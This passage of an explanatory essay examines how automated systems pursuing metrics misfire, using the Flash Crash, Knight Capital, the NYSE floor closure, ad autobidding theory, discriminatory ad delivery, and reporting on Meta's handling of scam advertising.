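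According to the CFTC and SEC staff, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second stretch but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Volume was very high, yet by 2:45:28 buy orders in the order book had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. The fund company's algorithm followed a fixed rule rather than searching for the best action, but it failed in the way extremal Goodhart describes. Volume had been a good guide to how much the market could absorb until conditions became extreme.

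At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange's software stops matching orders when a chain of triggered orders would move the price by more than six index points. Traders can still add, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market then reopens with an auction. When E-mini trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price stabilized and soon began to rise.

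The trouble lasted longer in individual stocks. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels, many of them from ordinary customers. The exchanges later canceled these trades, so people outside the trading firms undid some of the worst damage.

### The same company's earlier sale

In the previous 12 months, traders had made only two single-day sales of E-minis that were as large, one of them by the same company. That time, its staff entered some orders by hand during the day and also used several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on May 6.

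The comparison suggests that case-by-case judgment can protect a company from its own metric. A trader entering orders by hand would probably have noticed the price collapsing and stopped. But an algorithm with a minimum price would also have stopped. The earlier sale involved more hand trading, but it also used algorithms that considered price and took place in a calmer market.

A trader who stopped selling would also have served the company's interests, since nobody wants to sell while prices are collapsing. This kind of restraint differs from giving up a profit to spare someone else. The people who chose the algorithm on May 6 had left out something the company itself cared about.

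The seller, Waddell & Reed, disputed its role. It said its trades were only about 1% of the day's volume and that the market could normally absorb them easily, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. A day's volume is a poor comparison for a sale made in 20 minutes, but the company has a point that it didn't cause the crash alone. Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader who had been placing large sell orders he meant to cancel, later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. How much those orders contributed to the May 6 crash remains disputed.

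### What the fastest traders did

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined E-mini trades from May 6 and the three days before it. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day while keeping their holdings small, and classed the 16 busiest of these as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers.

| | High-frequency traders | Other market makers |
|---|---|---|
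| Average number of active accounts, May 3–5 | 15 | 189 |
| Share of trading volume, May 3–5 | 34% | 10% |
| Share of trading volume, May 6 | 29% | 9% |
| Largest net holding, in contracts | about 4,000 | about 1,500 |
| Changed how they traded as prices fell | no clear sign | yes |

The last row comes from comparing each group's holdings with the price, second by second. High-frequency traders normally bought as the price rose and sold as it fell, and they kept doing this during the crash. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped sharply. The other market makers kept what they had bought until after the pause.

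The fast traders were too small to stop the fall even if they had wanted to. During the fall, large sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than large buyers bought. Other traders bought most of the excess, and many of them were probably selling shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market.

The Flash Crash study by Kirilenko and colleagues is only indirect evidence about automation. They classified accounts by how they traded, and many of the slower market makers presumably used software too. E-mini traders also had no duty to keep buying when prices fell.

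People did intervene in the stock market, but their caution made matters worse because others depended on them to keep trading. The CFTC and SEC staff found that many firms' systems paused automatically after the sharp price moves, leaving employees to decide whether to resume. Some firms offered to trade less or at less favorable prices, and a significant number withdrew completely. Each had good reasons, such as the risk that their data were wrong or that an exchange would later cancel their trades, but together they left some stocks with almost no buyers.

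NYSE specialists, each responsible for trading in particular stocks, once had a duty to step in when buyers or sellers were missing. In return, according to InvestmentNews' *Are high-tech market makers making a mess of the markets?*, they could see the supply and demand for their stocks and earn the spread. A few months after the crash, SEC chair Mary Schapiro asked whether modern trading firms should have a similar obligation "in tough times". So at least some of the restraint people had shown on the old floor came from a rule and a reward for obeying it.

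### Knight Capital's faulty software

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, because of a software failure. Its program wasn't pursuing a metric, but the case is still useful because people at Knight had every reason to stop the program and the authority to do so, yet took about 45 minutes to stop it.

Knight handled roughly a tenth of trading in US-listed stocks. One of its systems split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traced the failure to a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg used a counter to determine when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

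In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened on August 1, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it didn't detect that the customers' orders were already complete.

That server received 212 customer orders, and Knight's system made 4 million trades in response. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning. In 37 stocks, it accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%, so other investors got better or worse prices than they would have otherwise.

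The staff had several chances to prevent or limit this. Beginning about an hour and a half before the market opened, the system sent employees 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior employees saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software enforced the limit. The monitoring screen didn't display limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

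Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Technicians looked for the fault while the orders continued. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then began running Power Peg as well.

Knight's employees didn't have to choose between the firm's profits and anyone else's welfare, since each minute of delay eventually cost the firm about $10 million on average. They were slow because they didn't understand what was happening and because someone had to decide to stop the system. Software that automatically shuts down a strategy when its losses pass a limit can work before anyone has found the cause, and at least one of Knight's trading groups already had it for certain strategies.

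### The New York floor without people

By 2020, algorithms did most US stock trading, but the NYSE still had a trading floor. Floor brokers handled orders for clients. Designated market makers, who had replaced the specialists, helped keep trading in their assigned stocks orderly. On March 23, 2020, the exchange closed the floor because of COVID-19 and moved all trading to its electronic system.

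Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, used the closure to estimate the floor's value. Because the pandemic was disrupting every market, they compared the change in NYSE stocks with the change in stocks on Nasdaq, which has no floor. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in a group that didn't experience the event from the change in the group that did. If the spread on NYSE stocks had risen from 10 cents to 16 and the spread on similar Nasdaq stocks from 10 to 15, the estimated effect of the closure would be one cent.

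Spreads and pricing errors rose on the NYSE relative to Nasdaq. A pricing error is a temporary gap between a stock's price and its underlying value, as estimated from how the price moves. Dominik Roesch's university, the University at Buffalo (2023), reports that these errors increased by 2–6%. The effect on each trade is modest, but it applies to everyone who trades those stocks. In an earlier version of the paper, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, the effects were strongest around the opening and closing auctions, when traders have the most to work out about each price.

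The method assumes that the pandemic would otherwise have affected both groups of stocks alike. That is a strong assumption for March 2020, because the two exchanges list different kinds of companies. The floor's staged reopening provides a useful check, since some floor brokers returned in late May and some designated market makers in June. Brogaard and colleagues conclude from these partial reopenings that meeting in person helps traders exchange valuable information that algorithms lack.

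Other evidence is less favorable to the floor. In July 2020, the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* found "a mixed picture" in the research then available, although the NYSE's own analysis also showed wider spreads during the closure. A later study, *Vestigial Tails?*, found that price changes in the NYSE's closing auction, which sets each stock's official price for the day, were more likely to reverse afterward than those in Nasdaq's. This suggests that late orders had pushed prices away from where they should have been. The NYSE lets floor brokers submit auction orders later than other traders can, and evidence from the floor closure suggested that these late orders were the cause. The problem was worse when last-minute imbalances were larger.

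The two studies partly measure different things. A floor broker could narrow spreads by helping clients find someone to trade with, while also letting them submit large orders at the last minute. The studies' results for the closing auction are still hard to reconcile, so the case for the floor is stronger at the opening than at the close.

### Restraint or information?

Roesch says the floor helped because traders could pass on information in ways that aren't possible in electronic trading, and because clients could give brokers some latitude in carrying out orders. For example, a broker might hear that another client wants to buy a large block of shares and hold back a sale until the two orders can be matched.

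That is case-by-case judgment, and the closure took some of it away. But the broker uses it to get the better price the client asked for. The studies measured spreads and price errors, and none recorded brokers giving up profitable trades because they would hurt someone else. Most of the evidence fits people having useful knowledge that the software lacked, as with the German news editor, who beat the algorithm when the news was surprising.

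*Impersonal efficiency and dangers of a fully automated securities exchange*, a report for the British government, argues by contrast that automation eroded the informal norms of trading floors along with human judgment, and treats the Flash Crash as one of the consequences. The idea is plausible, because a trader who takes advantage of a colleague on the floor may need a favor an hour later, while an anonymous order book gives traders no such reason to treat each other decently. A better test would follow individual brokers and compare how they treated people they expected to meet again with how they treated strangers.

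Norms can also protect insiders at the expense of everyone else. The report describes mistrust of floor brokers and specialists as one of the causes of automation, and that mistrust may have been partly deserved.

### Limits set in advance

After the Flash Crash, regulators mostly added rules that software could enforce. In November 2010, the SEC adopted a market access rule for brokers that send orders to exchanges. Before an order leaves the firm, the broker's systems must check whether it would exceed a limit on the firm's or customer's total exposure. They must also block orders whose price, size or duplication suggests a mistake. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

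This rule already applied to Knight when its system failed. Its chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012, but it said only that Knight had "processes" for complying, and nobody noticed that this was different from saying that Knight complied. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). Such a rule therefore restrains a program only after someone has built the check and connected it to the orders.

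Price bands work at the exchanges instead. Under a system introduced in 2013, US exchanges don't allow a stock to trade too far from its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large stocks, the limit is 5% in either direction for most of the day, so a stock that has averaged $40 can trade between $38 and $42. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. The bands would have prevented the trades on May 6 that were 60% away from recent prices. They offer less protection against a slower accident, because a price that drifts by 10% over 45 minutes can stay inside the band as the average moves with it.

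Separate rules halt the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, halt it again if the fall reaches 13%, and close it for the day at 20%. The 7% halt happened four times in March 2020. A 15-minute halt gives people time to read the news and reconsider, unlike the five-second pause in 2010, which was only long enough for orders to collect.

A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders and stops it from sending more. Since 2018, European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have one. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by lawyers at WilmerHale, draws a stricter lesson from the Knight order, that firms should have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Such a control would have acted without waiting for Knight's technicians to find the missed server.

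Unlike one trader's decision to stop competing on speed, a price band binds everyone on the exchange, so nobody gains by ignoring it. But it applies to justified trades as well as foolish ones. On August 24, 2015, the bands triggered nearly 1,300 halts, mostly in exchange-traded funds, and the halts made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth.

The price bands began as a pilot and became permanent in 2019, and the market access rule has no end date. But the bands were designed for regular trading hours, and exchanges have since been moving toward trading through most of the night, when fewer orders are waiting and fewer people are at work.

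In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. According to British regulators, limits in the bank's software blocked $255 billion of it outright and left the rest to the trader's judgment. The trader dismissed a list of 711 warnings, only the first few of which were visible without scrolling. An algorithm then sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader canceled the order.

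## Automated ad bidding: from an advertiser's target to a bid

When someone searches the web or scrolls through a feed, the platform usually auctions the ad space just before the page appears. A large retailer can enter millions of these auctions a day, too many for anyone at the company to approve each bid. Even before autobidders, campaign managers made decisions that each applied to thousands of auctions, rather than approving bids one by one.

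### What the campaign manager handed over

A manager running search ads by hand chose keywords, wrote the ads and set the most the company would pay for a click on each group of keywords, such as 80 cents for "running shoes" and $1.20 for "marathon shoes". After a week or so, the manager looked at which clicks had led to sales and changed the bids.

With an autobidder, the advertiser states a goal instead of setting each bid. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Google researchers, describes several versions. The oldest gets as many clicks as it can from a daily budget. A newer one seeks as many conversions (sales or sign-ups) as possible at an average cost no higher than a stated target. Another accounts for the value of each sale. For each auction, the software predicts how likely the person seeing the ad is to buy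 and sets a bid. The company selling the ad space often also supplies the software that bids on the advertiser's behalf.

By late 2026, Google and Meta could automate nearly everything else. A single campaign in Google's Performance Max covers all of Google's ad space, and the advertiser supplies a budget, a goal, text and images, and hints about likely customers (Rijo, *Explaining Performance Max*, 2026). In ordinary search campaigns, Google's AI Max features match ads to searches, customize the text and choose which page of the advertiser's site to open (Digital Matters, *What Is AI Max for Search?*, 2026). Google planned to start automatically moving campaigns with certain older features to AI Max in September 2026, and to move Dynamic Search Ads campaigns in 2027 (Adegbola, *Google sets AI Max migration timeline for Search campaigns*, 2026).

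Meta's equivalent is Advantage+, which chooses the audience, where ads appear and how the budget is divided. Advantage+'s annualized revenue passed $75 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land, a trade publication. Meta's total advertising revenue in the second quarter was $59.4 billion (MediaPost, *Meta Boosts Advertising In Q2, Tries To Reassure Investors On AI*), so Advantage+ accounted for a little under a third of it. Meta had reportedly aimed to let advertisers supply only a product image and a budget by the end of 2026 (Social Media Today). EMARKETER's *Meta expands AI business assistant to all advertisers* describes Advantage+ as already usable end to end.

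An advertiser who accepts all of this still sets the goal and the budget, though even that could change. Meta now lets advertisers connect their accounts to outside AI agents that manage campaigns, according to PYMNTS's *Meta’s AI Is Delivering but Comes With a Hefty Price Tag*.

### The bidding problem

In its standard form, the autobidder's task is to

maximize Σ *v*ⱼ*x*ⱼ

subject to Σ *v*ⱼ*x*ⱼ ≥ τ Σ *p*ⱼ and Σ *p*ⱼ ≤ *B*

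Here *x*ⱼ is 1 if the autobidder wins auction *j* and 0 if it loses, *v*ⱼ is the predicted value of winning, and *p*ⱼ is the amount paid, which is zero after a loss. The target τ is the value the advertiser wants per dollar spent, and *B* is the budget. An advertiser who wants $4 of sales for each dollar of advertising sets τ to 4. A limit of $2 per sale is equivalent to setting τ to 0.5, with value counted in sales.

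Most of the theory assumes a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A company that wants profit should then bid exactly what an ad is worth to it. Any additional ads it won by bidding higher would cost more than they are worth.

An autobidder with a target should often bid more than that. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) shows why with a small example, which scales the values so that the target is one unit of value per unit of spending.

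| Ads | Value | Price | Value minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Third | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| All three | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The autobidder wins the first two ads by bidding their true value. If it multiplies all its bids by 7/6, its bid on the third ad rises from 7 to about 8.17, which beats the rival bid of 8. The autobidder then has 15 units of value for a price of 15, so it still meets the target. A fourth ad remains too expensive.

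The 7/6 is the bid multiplier. When each ad is a tiny part of the campaign, the best strategy is to use the same multiplier for every ad, so the autobidder has to find only one number. It can do this by raising the multiplier while the campaign is doing better than its target and lowering it when the campaign falls short.

A profit maximizer would buy the first two ads, keep the surplus of 1 and stop. The autobidder spends that surplus on more ads, because payments appear in its constraints but not in what it maximizes. It stops when it reaches the target, uses up the budget or has no more ads to win.

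Suppose the units are hundreds of dollars and the target is $2 per sale. The first two ads, run many times, produce 400 sales for $700, or $1.75 each. The third produces 350 sales for $800, or about $2.29 each. Together, the three ads cost exactly $2 per sale, so a manager who sees only the average may not realize that nearly half the sales cost more than the target.

Those sales are a mistake only if they cost more than they earn. The third ad adds $250 of profit if each sale earns the company $3 before advertising, but loses $100 if each earns $2. The company could avoid that loss by lowering its target to $1.75, but to choose that target it would have to know how the cost rises with each additional batch of sales. Paes Leme and colleagues suggest that advertisers like average targets because they can check them against their own records and because businesses judge marketing departments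 by such totals.

Autobidding is an unusually clear example of software removing the tendency to stop short of a limit. A manager who was getting sales for $1.75 each under a $2 limit might have left the campaign alone, whereas an autobidder is built to use the remaining room. But the mathematics doesn't show that managers actually held back, and a manager who expects to lose any unspent budget next year also has a reason to spend more.

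### When all the advertisers use autobidders

Overbidding can also take ads away from the companies that value them most. Deng, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World*, give an example with two advertisers and two ad slots. In round numbers, with each advertiser required to get at least a dollar of value per dollar spent, it might look like this:

| | Slot A | Slot B |
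|---|---|---|
| Value to a shoe shop | $100 | $1 |
| Value to a hotel | $0 | $100 |

The best outcome gives slot A to the shop and slot B to the hotel, for a total value of $200. But the shop wins slot A for nothing, because the hotel doesn't want it, which leaves the shop's autobidder $100 of slack. If it sets its multiplier to 150, it bids $150 for slot B and beats the hotel's $100. The shop then gets $101 of value for $100, so it meets its target. The hotel would have to pay $150 to win slot B, which is worth only $100 to it, so it gets nothing. Neither autobidder can do better by changing its own multiplier, and the total value is $101, about half the optimum.

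In this kind of auction, the total value advertisers receive is at least half of the best possible total. *Auction Design in an Auto-bidding Setting* (Mehta, 2022) outlines why. Some slots go to the advertiser who values them most, and these contribute as much as they would in the best outcome. The winner of any other slot must pay at least what it was worth to the advertiser who valued it most. Since no advertiser spends more than the value it receives, the total value is at least the sum of those payments. The best possible total consists of the value from the correctly assigned slots and the value the other slots could have produced. The actual total is at least as large as each of these parts, so it is at least half of their sum.

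Welfare in these results means value to advertisers, limited by what they are willing and able to pay. It doesn't include effects on the people who see the ads.

Deng and colleagues propose giving each advertiser a boost, which is added to its bid when the auction picks a winner and subtracted from its price if it wins. If the boost is *c* times the advertiser's value, the auction achieves at least (*c* + 1)/(*c* + 2) of the optimum, which is one half with no boost, two thirds when *c* is 1 and 80% when *c* is 3. When *c* is 1, the hotel's score for slot B would be at least $200, and the shop would have to pay $199 to win it, far more than both slots are worth to the shop.

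Because boosts come off the price, the platform's revenue approaches zero as *c* grows. But in tests by Deng and colleagues, a well-chosen boost increased both welfare and revenue. Boosts also require the platform to know the advertisers' values, which it may not if another company runs the autobidder. Mehta found that without those values, an auction that sometimes gives the slot to the lower of two close bids could guarantee about 53% with two bidders. As the number of bidders grows, no truthful auction that treats them all alike can guarantee more than half. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) reports that even approximating the best equilibrium is computationally hard.

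These are worst cases, and real auctions differ from the model. For example, Google's ad exchange switched in 2019 to first-price auctions, in which winners pay what they bid.

Autobidders also have to reach an equilibrium before it can describe their bids. In the model used by Paes Leme and colleagues, two autobidders that adjust continuously always settle down, but three can cycle forever. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that the bids can also be chaotic. It constructs markets whose autobidders imitate Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for chaotic behavior. A tiny difference in the starting bids then grows exponentially, so nobody can forecast the bids far ahead. If the autobidders adjust in large, separate steps, two bidders and two ads are enough to produce chaos.

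Anagnostides and colleagues constructed elaborate markets to imitate the circuit, and they didn't measure how often actual ad auctions behave this way. They also cite proofs that closely related bidding methods achieve at least half the optimum even if the bids never settle. Chaos would therefore make planning harder for an advertiser, but it wouldn't necessarily leave advertisers as a group worse off than a bad equilibrium would.

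### Sales that would have happened anyway

So far, we have assumed that the value of each ad is known. In practice, the autobidder relies on attribution, the rules for deciding which ad gets credit for a sale. If someone clicks on an ad and then buys, the ad usually gets credit, even if the person was going to buy anyway. Because the metric counts credited sales, it can overstate the number of extra sales, which is what the advertiser wants to increase.

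The difference can reverse the ranking of two ads, as in this made-up example for a shoe shop.

| | Ads on searches for the shop's name | Ads on searches for "running shoes" |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $200 | $200 |
| Credited sales | 100 | 40 |
| Sales that would have happened anyway | 98 | 10 |
| Extra sales | 2 | 30 |
| Cost per credited sale | $2.00 | $5.00 |
| Cost per extra sale | $100.00 | $6.67 |

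The ads on the shop's own name score better on the metric, but they add almost no sales. They also let the shop spend more on other ads. If the target is an average of $4 per credited sale, the 140 credited sales allow $560 of spending, but the shop has spent only $400. An autobidder would use the other $160 to buy ads that cost more than $4 per credited sale. So an error in attribution can raise the shop's bids even in auctions where attribution is accurate.

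People at eBay made the same mistake. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports large experiments in which eBay stopped buying search ads for some searches or in some regions and compared sales. Ads on searches for eBay's own name had no measurable short-term benefit. When eBay stopped paying for them, nearly everyone who would have clicked on them clicked on the unpaid link to its site instead. On other searches, ads did bring in new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on regular customers who would have bought anyway, and the average return was negative. Estimates made without experiments had been several times too high, because people who click on an ad for something are often already planning to buy it.

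Software already updated the bids on eBay's enormous keyword list, so the case isn't a pure example of human bidding. But people set the budget, chose how to judge the spending, and could have stopped at any time. They also had a strong financial reason to stop, so a bad measurement explains their spending better than a lack of restraint does. An autobidder given the same measurement would make the same mistake, probably faster and with less chance that someone would become suspicious of a particular keyword.

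A better metric helps whether a person or an algorithm is bidding. Meta offers an option that aims for conversions that would not have happened without the ads, rather than all conversions credited to them. It reached an annual revenue rate of several billion dollars within seven months of launch, according to PPC Land. Advertisers who use it rely on an estimate from Meta, which also sells them the ads. They can check the estimate using eBay's method of withholding ads from some people or places.

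Other companies exploit the metric deliberately, which is adversarial Goodhart. Some websites exist only to carry ads. They attract visitors cheaply, crowd their pages with ad slots and reload them often, so they can sell many ad views at low prices. Software set to buy the cheapest views will buy these, although hardly anyone is paying attention to the ads. In 2023, the Association of National Advertisers, an American trade group, found that such sites received 15% of the spending and 21% of the ad views in the campaigns it studied. Advertisers can respond by giving the software a list of sites to avoid, without reviewing individual bids.

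### Job and housing ads that miss part of the audience

Advertisers bear most of the cost of a bad attribution rule, and their budgets limit how much they can lose. Other people can miss out on a job or a home when the software doesn't show them the ad.

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica showed that advertisers could explicitly choose to discriminate on Facebook by excluding people with particular "ethnic affinities" from a housing ad's audience. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested whether Facebook's software would skew the audience when the advertiser made no such choice. They spent more than $8,500 on ads and compared those with identical targeting.

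Changing the budget alone changed who saw the ad. Men made up more than 55% of the audience when the budget was very low and less than 45% when it was high. A likely reason is that other advertisers bid more to reach women, so a low-budget ad loses those auctions.

The content of the ad mattered much more. When Ali and colleagues asked Facebook to seek clicks, it delivered their job ads as follows:

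| Job advertised | Audience in the most extreme cases |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry | 90% male and 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% female |
| Taxi company | 75% Black |

Housing ads also reached different audiences, more than 72% Black for some ads and about 51% for others. The set of ads was small, so the percentages don't describe job or housing ads in general, but they show that neutral targeting doesn't guarantee a neutral audience.

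Facebook's auction ranks ads by a score, which is the advertiser's bid times the predicted chance that the person will take the desired action, plus a measure of the ad's quality. Suppose the software predicts that 1.1% of men will click on an ad for a lumber job and 1% on an ad for a cashier job. If the bids and quality scores are equal, the lumber ad wins every time the two compete to be shown to a man, so a small difference in predicted interest can become a large difference in who sees each job ad.

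Ali and colleagues also ran ads with images so transparent that people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the ads differently depending on the hidden picture. Viewers couldn't have been reacting to the images, so Facebook's software had probably classified the images and used the result to choose an audience.

Nobody at the company placing the ad had to intend this result, and nobody there would have seen it happen. A recruiter who noticed that an ad was going almost entirely to men could have changed the picture or stopped the campaign, but couldn't have rejected the individual choices that produced the skew. People had not necessarily done better before. Human advertisers chose to use the exclusion tools, and Facebook agreed to remove age, gender and some location targeting from housing, job and credit ads only as part of a legal settlement.

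### The settlement and its metric

Meta settled with the US Department of Justice in 2022 and agreed to change how it delivers housing ads. In 2023 it introduced a "variance reduction system", which it later extended to job and credit ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the system compares the people who have seen an ad with the people who were eligible to see it, then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to make the two groups more alike. The system doesn't receive any individual's sex or race.

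For sex, the measure is

variance = ½ × (|eligible share of men − actual share of men| + |eligible share of women − actual share of women|)

If the eligible audience is half men and the actual audience is 40% men, the variance is 10%. The lumber ads would have had a variance of 40% if their eligible audience had been half men. Among housing ads shown at least 1,000 times, Meta has to keep the variance below 10% for 91.7% of ads by sex and 81% by race. Meta estimates race from surnames and postal codes.

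This constrains the optimizer, and experiments by Imana and colleagues found that it reduces variance. But the constraint is also a metric, and it has gaps. It counts how often Meta shows an ad, not how many people see it, so showing an ad ten times to one woman counts as much as showing it once to ten women. An ad with a thousand views counts as much toward the target as one with a million, so Meta could comply while correcting mainly small ads. Meta could also even out an ad's audience by showing it to fewer people in the favored group, without reaching anyone new in the other.

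Imana and colleagues ran the same ads with and without Meta's system. Ads run with the system reached fewer people for the same money. The official reviewer, which Meta proposes and pays with the department's consent, couldn't have noticed the higher cost per person because Meta doesn't give it data on costs. The researchers also tested an alternative that splits an ad's budget. It cost advertisers less than Meta's system and reached more people in every group, so fairer delivery didn't have to reduce the number of people who saw a housing or job ad.

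The settlement also applied only to housing ads, and Meta has voluntarily extended it only to job and credit ads. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) points out that skewed delivery could also do harm in education, insurance and healthcare. Auditors have since found skew in how education ads are delivered, which may break anti-discrimination law.

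## Meta's scam advertisements and Google's search-ad prices

When a platform auctions ad space, its managers decide who may bid, what the minimum price is and how to treat suspicious bidders. Software then applies those decisions to billions of auctions. Internal documents show how managers at Meta and Google made some of these choices.

### Suspected scammers on Meta

Late in 2024, Meta's staff projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported this in November 2025, in the first article of a series reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Staff also estimated that users saw 15 billion ads with clear signs of fraud each day. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the revenue estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads, but declined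 to give a newer one.

Meta's software estimated how likely each advertiser was to be committing fraud, and the company banned only those it rated at least 95% likely. At 95% certainty, there are 19 scammers for every honest advertiser. If Meta could only ban an advertiser or do nothing, this threshold would therefore make sense only if banning one honest advertiser was as bad as leaving 19 scammers alone.

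In 2024, Meta added a third option, which was to make suspected scammers below the threshold pay more to win an auction. It called this policy "penalty bids". The table shows how this might work if Meta counted a suspect's bid at half its value, an honest rival bid $8, and the winner paid the lowest bid that would still have won.

| Suspect's bid | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
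| $12 | Wins and pays $8 | Loses |
| $20 | Wins and pays $8 | Wins and pays $16 |

The penalty keeps the first suspect's ad away from users, but Meta earns twice as much from the second. The effect on total revenue depends on how many suspects drop out. Stone said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall.

Other rules favored big spenders. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay active. The software that personalized ads treated a click on a scam as a sign of interest, so it showed more scams to the users most vulnerable to them.

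### A guardrail for revenue

In the first half of 2025, Meta's managers barred the team that vetted advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15% of the company's revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge urged caution, noting that this limit included revenue lost from honest ads that the team blocked by mistake. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit.

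Comparing the small allowance with the projected $16 billion understates how much the team could do, because Meta can sell a removed ad's space to another bidder and so loses less than the scammer was paying. This may explain how managers could also plan to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. Under the guardrail, though, the team would still have to stop once it had cost the company a set amount, however many scams remained.

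Managers also compared the revenue with the likely penalties. In a November 2024 document, staff calculated that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that posed the most legal risk, almost certainly more than any regulatory settlement would cost. According to the same document, the company's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to act. Stone denied that this was Meta's policy.

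Meta's experience in China is the clearest evidence that the level of fraud depended on managers' choices. Chinese companies can advertise on Meta's platforms to people abroad, and staff found that 19% of the revenue from these advertisers came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut that to 9% in the second half of 2024. The team was then "asked to pause" after "follow-up from Zuck", according to an internal document. Meta disbanded it, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Horwitz and Tham couldn't establish exactly what part Zuckerberg played.

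Human review of individual ads sometimes helped scammers. Meta's software often shut down suspicious ads immediately, but ads bought through its main Chinese agencies stayed up until an employee had checked them, which could take days or never happen. Meta called this "mistake prevention", and software does block honest ads by mistake. But staff recognized that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

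In May 2025, staff examined 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, mostly under these protections. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible. Another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high." The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts that brought in $2.8 million a month from harmful ads, but first wanted to check that colleagues working on ad growth didn't object. Stone said the numbers weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

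### Pressure from governments

Meta's staff estimated that checking the identity of every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue, and that they could introduce the checks in any country within six weeks. Google said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers, so competition evidently didn't make such checks impossible. Meta's managers chose a "reactive only" approach, under which the company would verify every advertiser only where the law required it. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and that verified advertisers already provided 70% of revenue.

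Taiwan required Meta to verify advertisers and threatened to fine it $180,000 for each scam ad from an unverified one. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company complied. Taiwan's government reported that investment scam ads fell by 96%, though it had also introduced other measures. But Meta's systems then showed the blocked ads more often in other countries, and staff noted that the harm would move there along with the revenue.

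In Japan, regulators judged Meta partly by searching its public ad library for scams. Meta employees worked out which searches the library's users ran, repeated them and deleted the suspicious ads they found. Stone said this was not misleading, because deleting the ads also removed them from Meta's platforms. But employees wrote that they wanted to make such content "not findable" for regulators and journalists. This is an example of adversarial Goodhart, because employees concentrated on the ads that regulators were likely to see.

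Automation also created problems. In test ads, Horwitz asked whether people wanted to earn 10% a week, and Meta's Advantage+ software suggested ten new versions. One included the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised steady income from a "proven system". The software recommended approving them all. Horwitz refused, partly because some of the claims would have broken Reuters' rule against false statements. Horwitz overrode the software on ethical grounds but wasn't trying to make money from the ads, and a real scammer would have had no reason to refuse.

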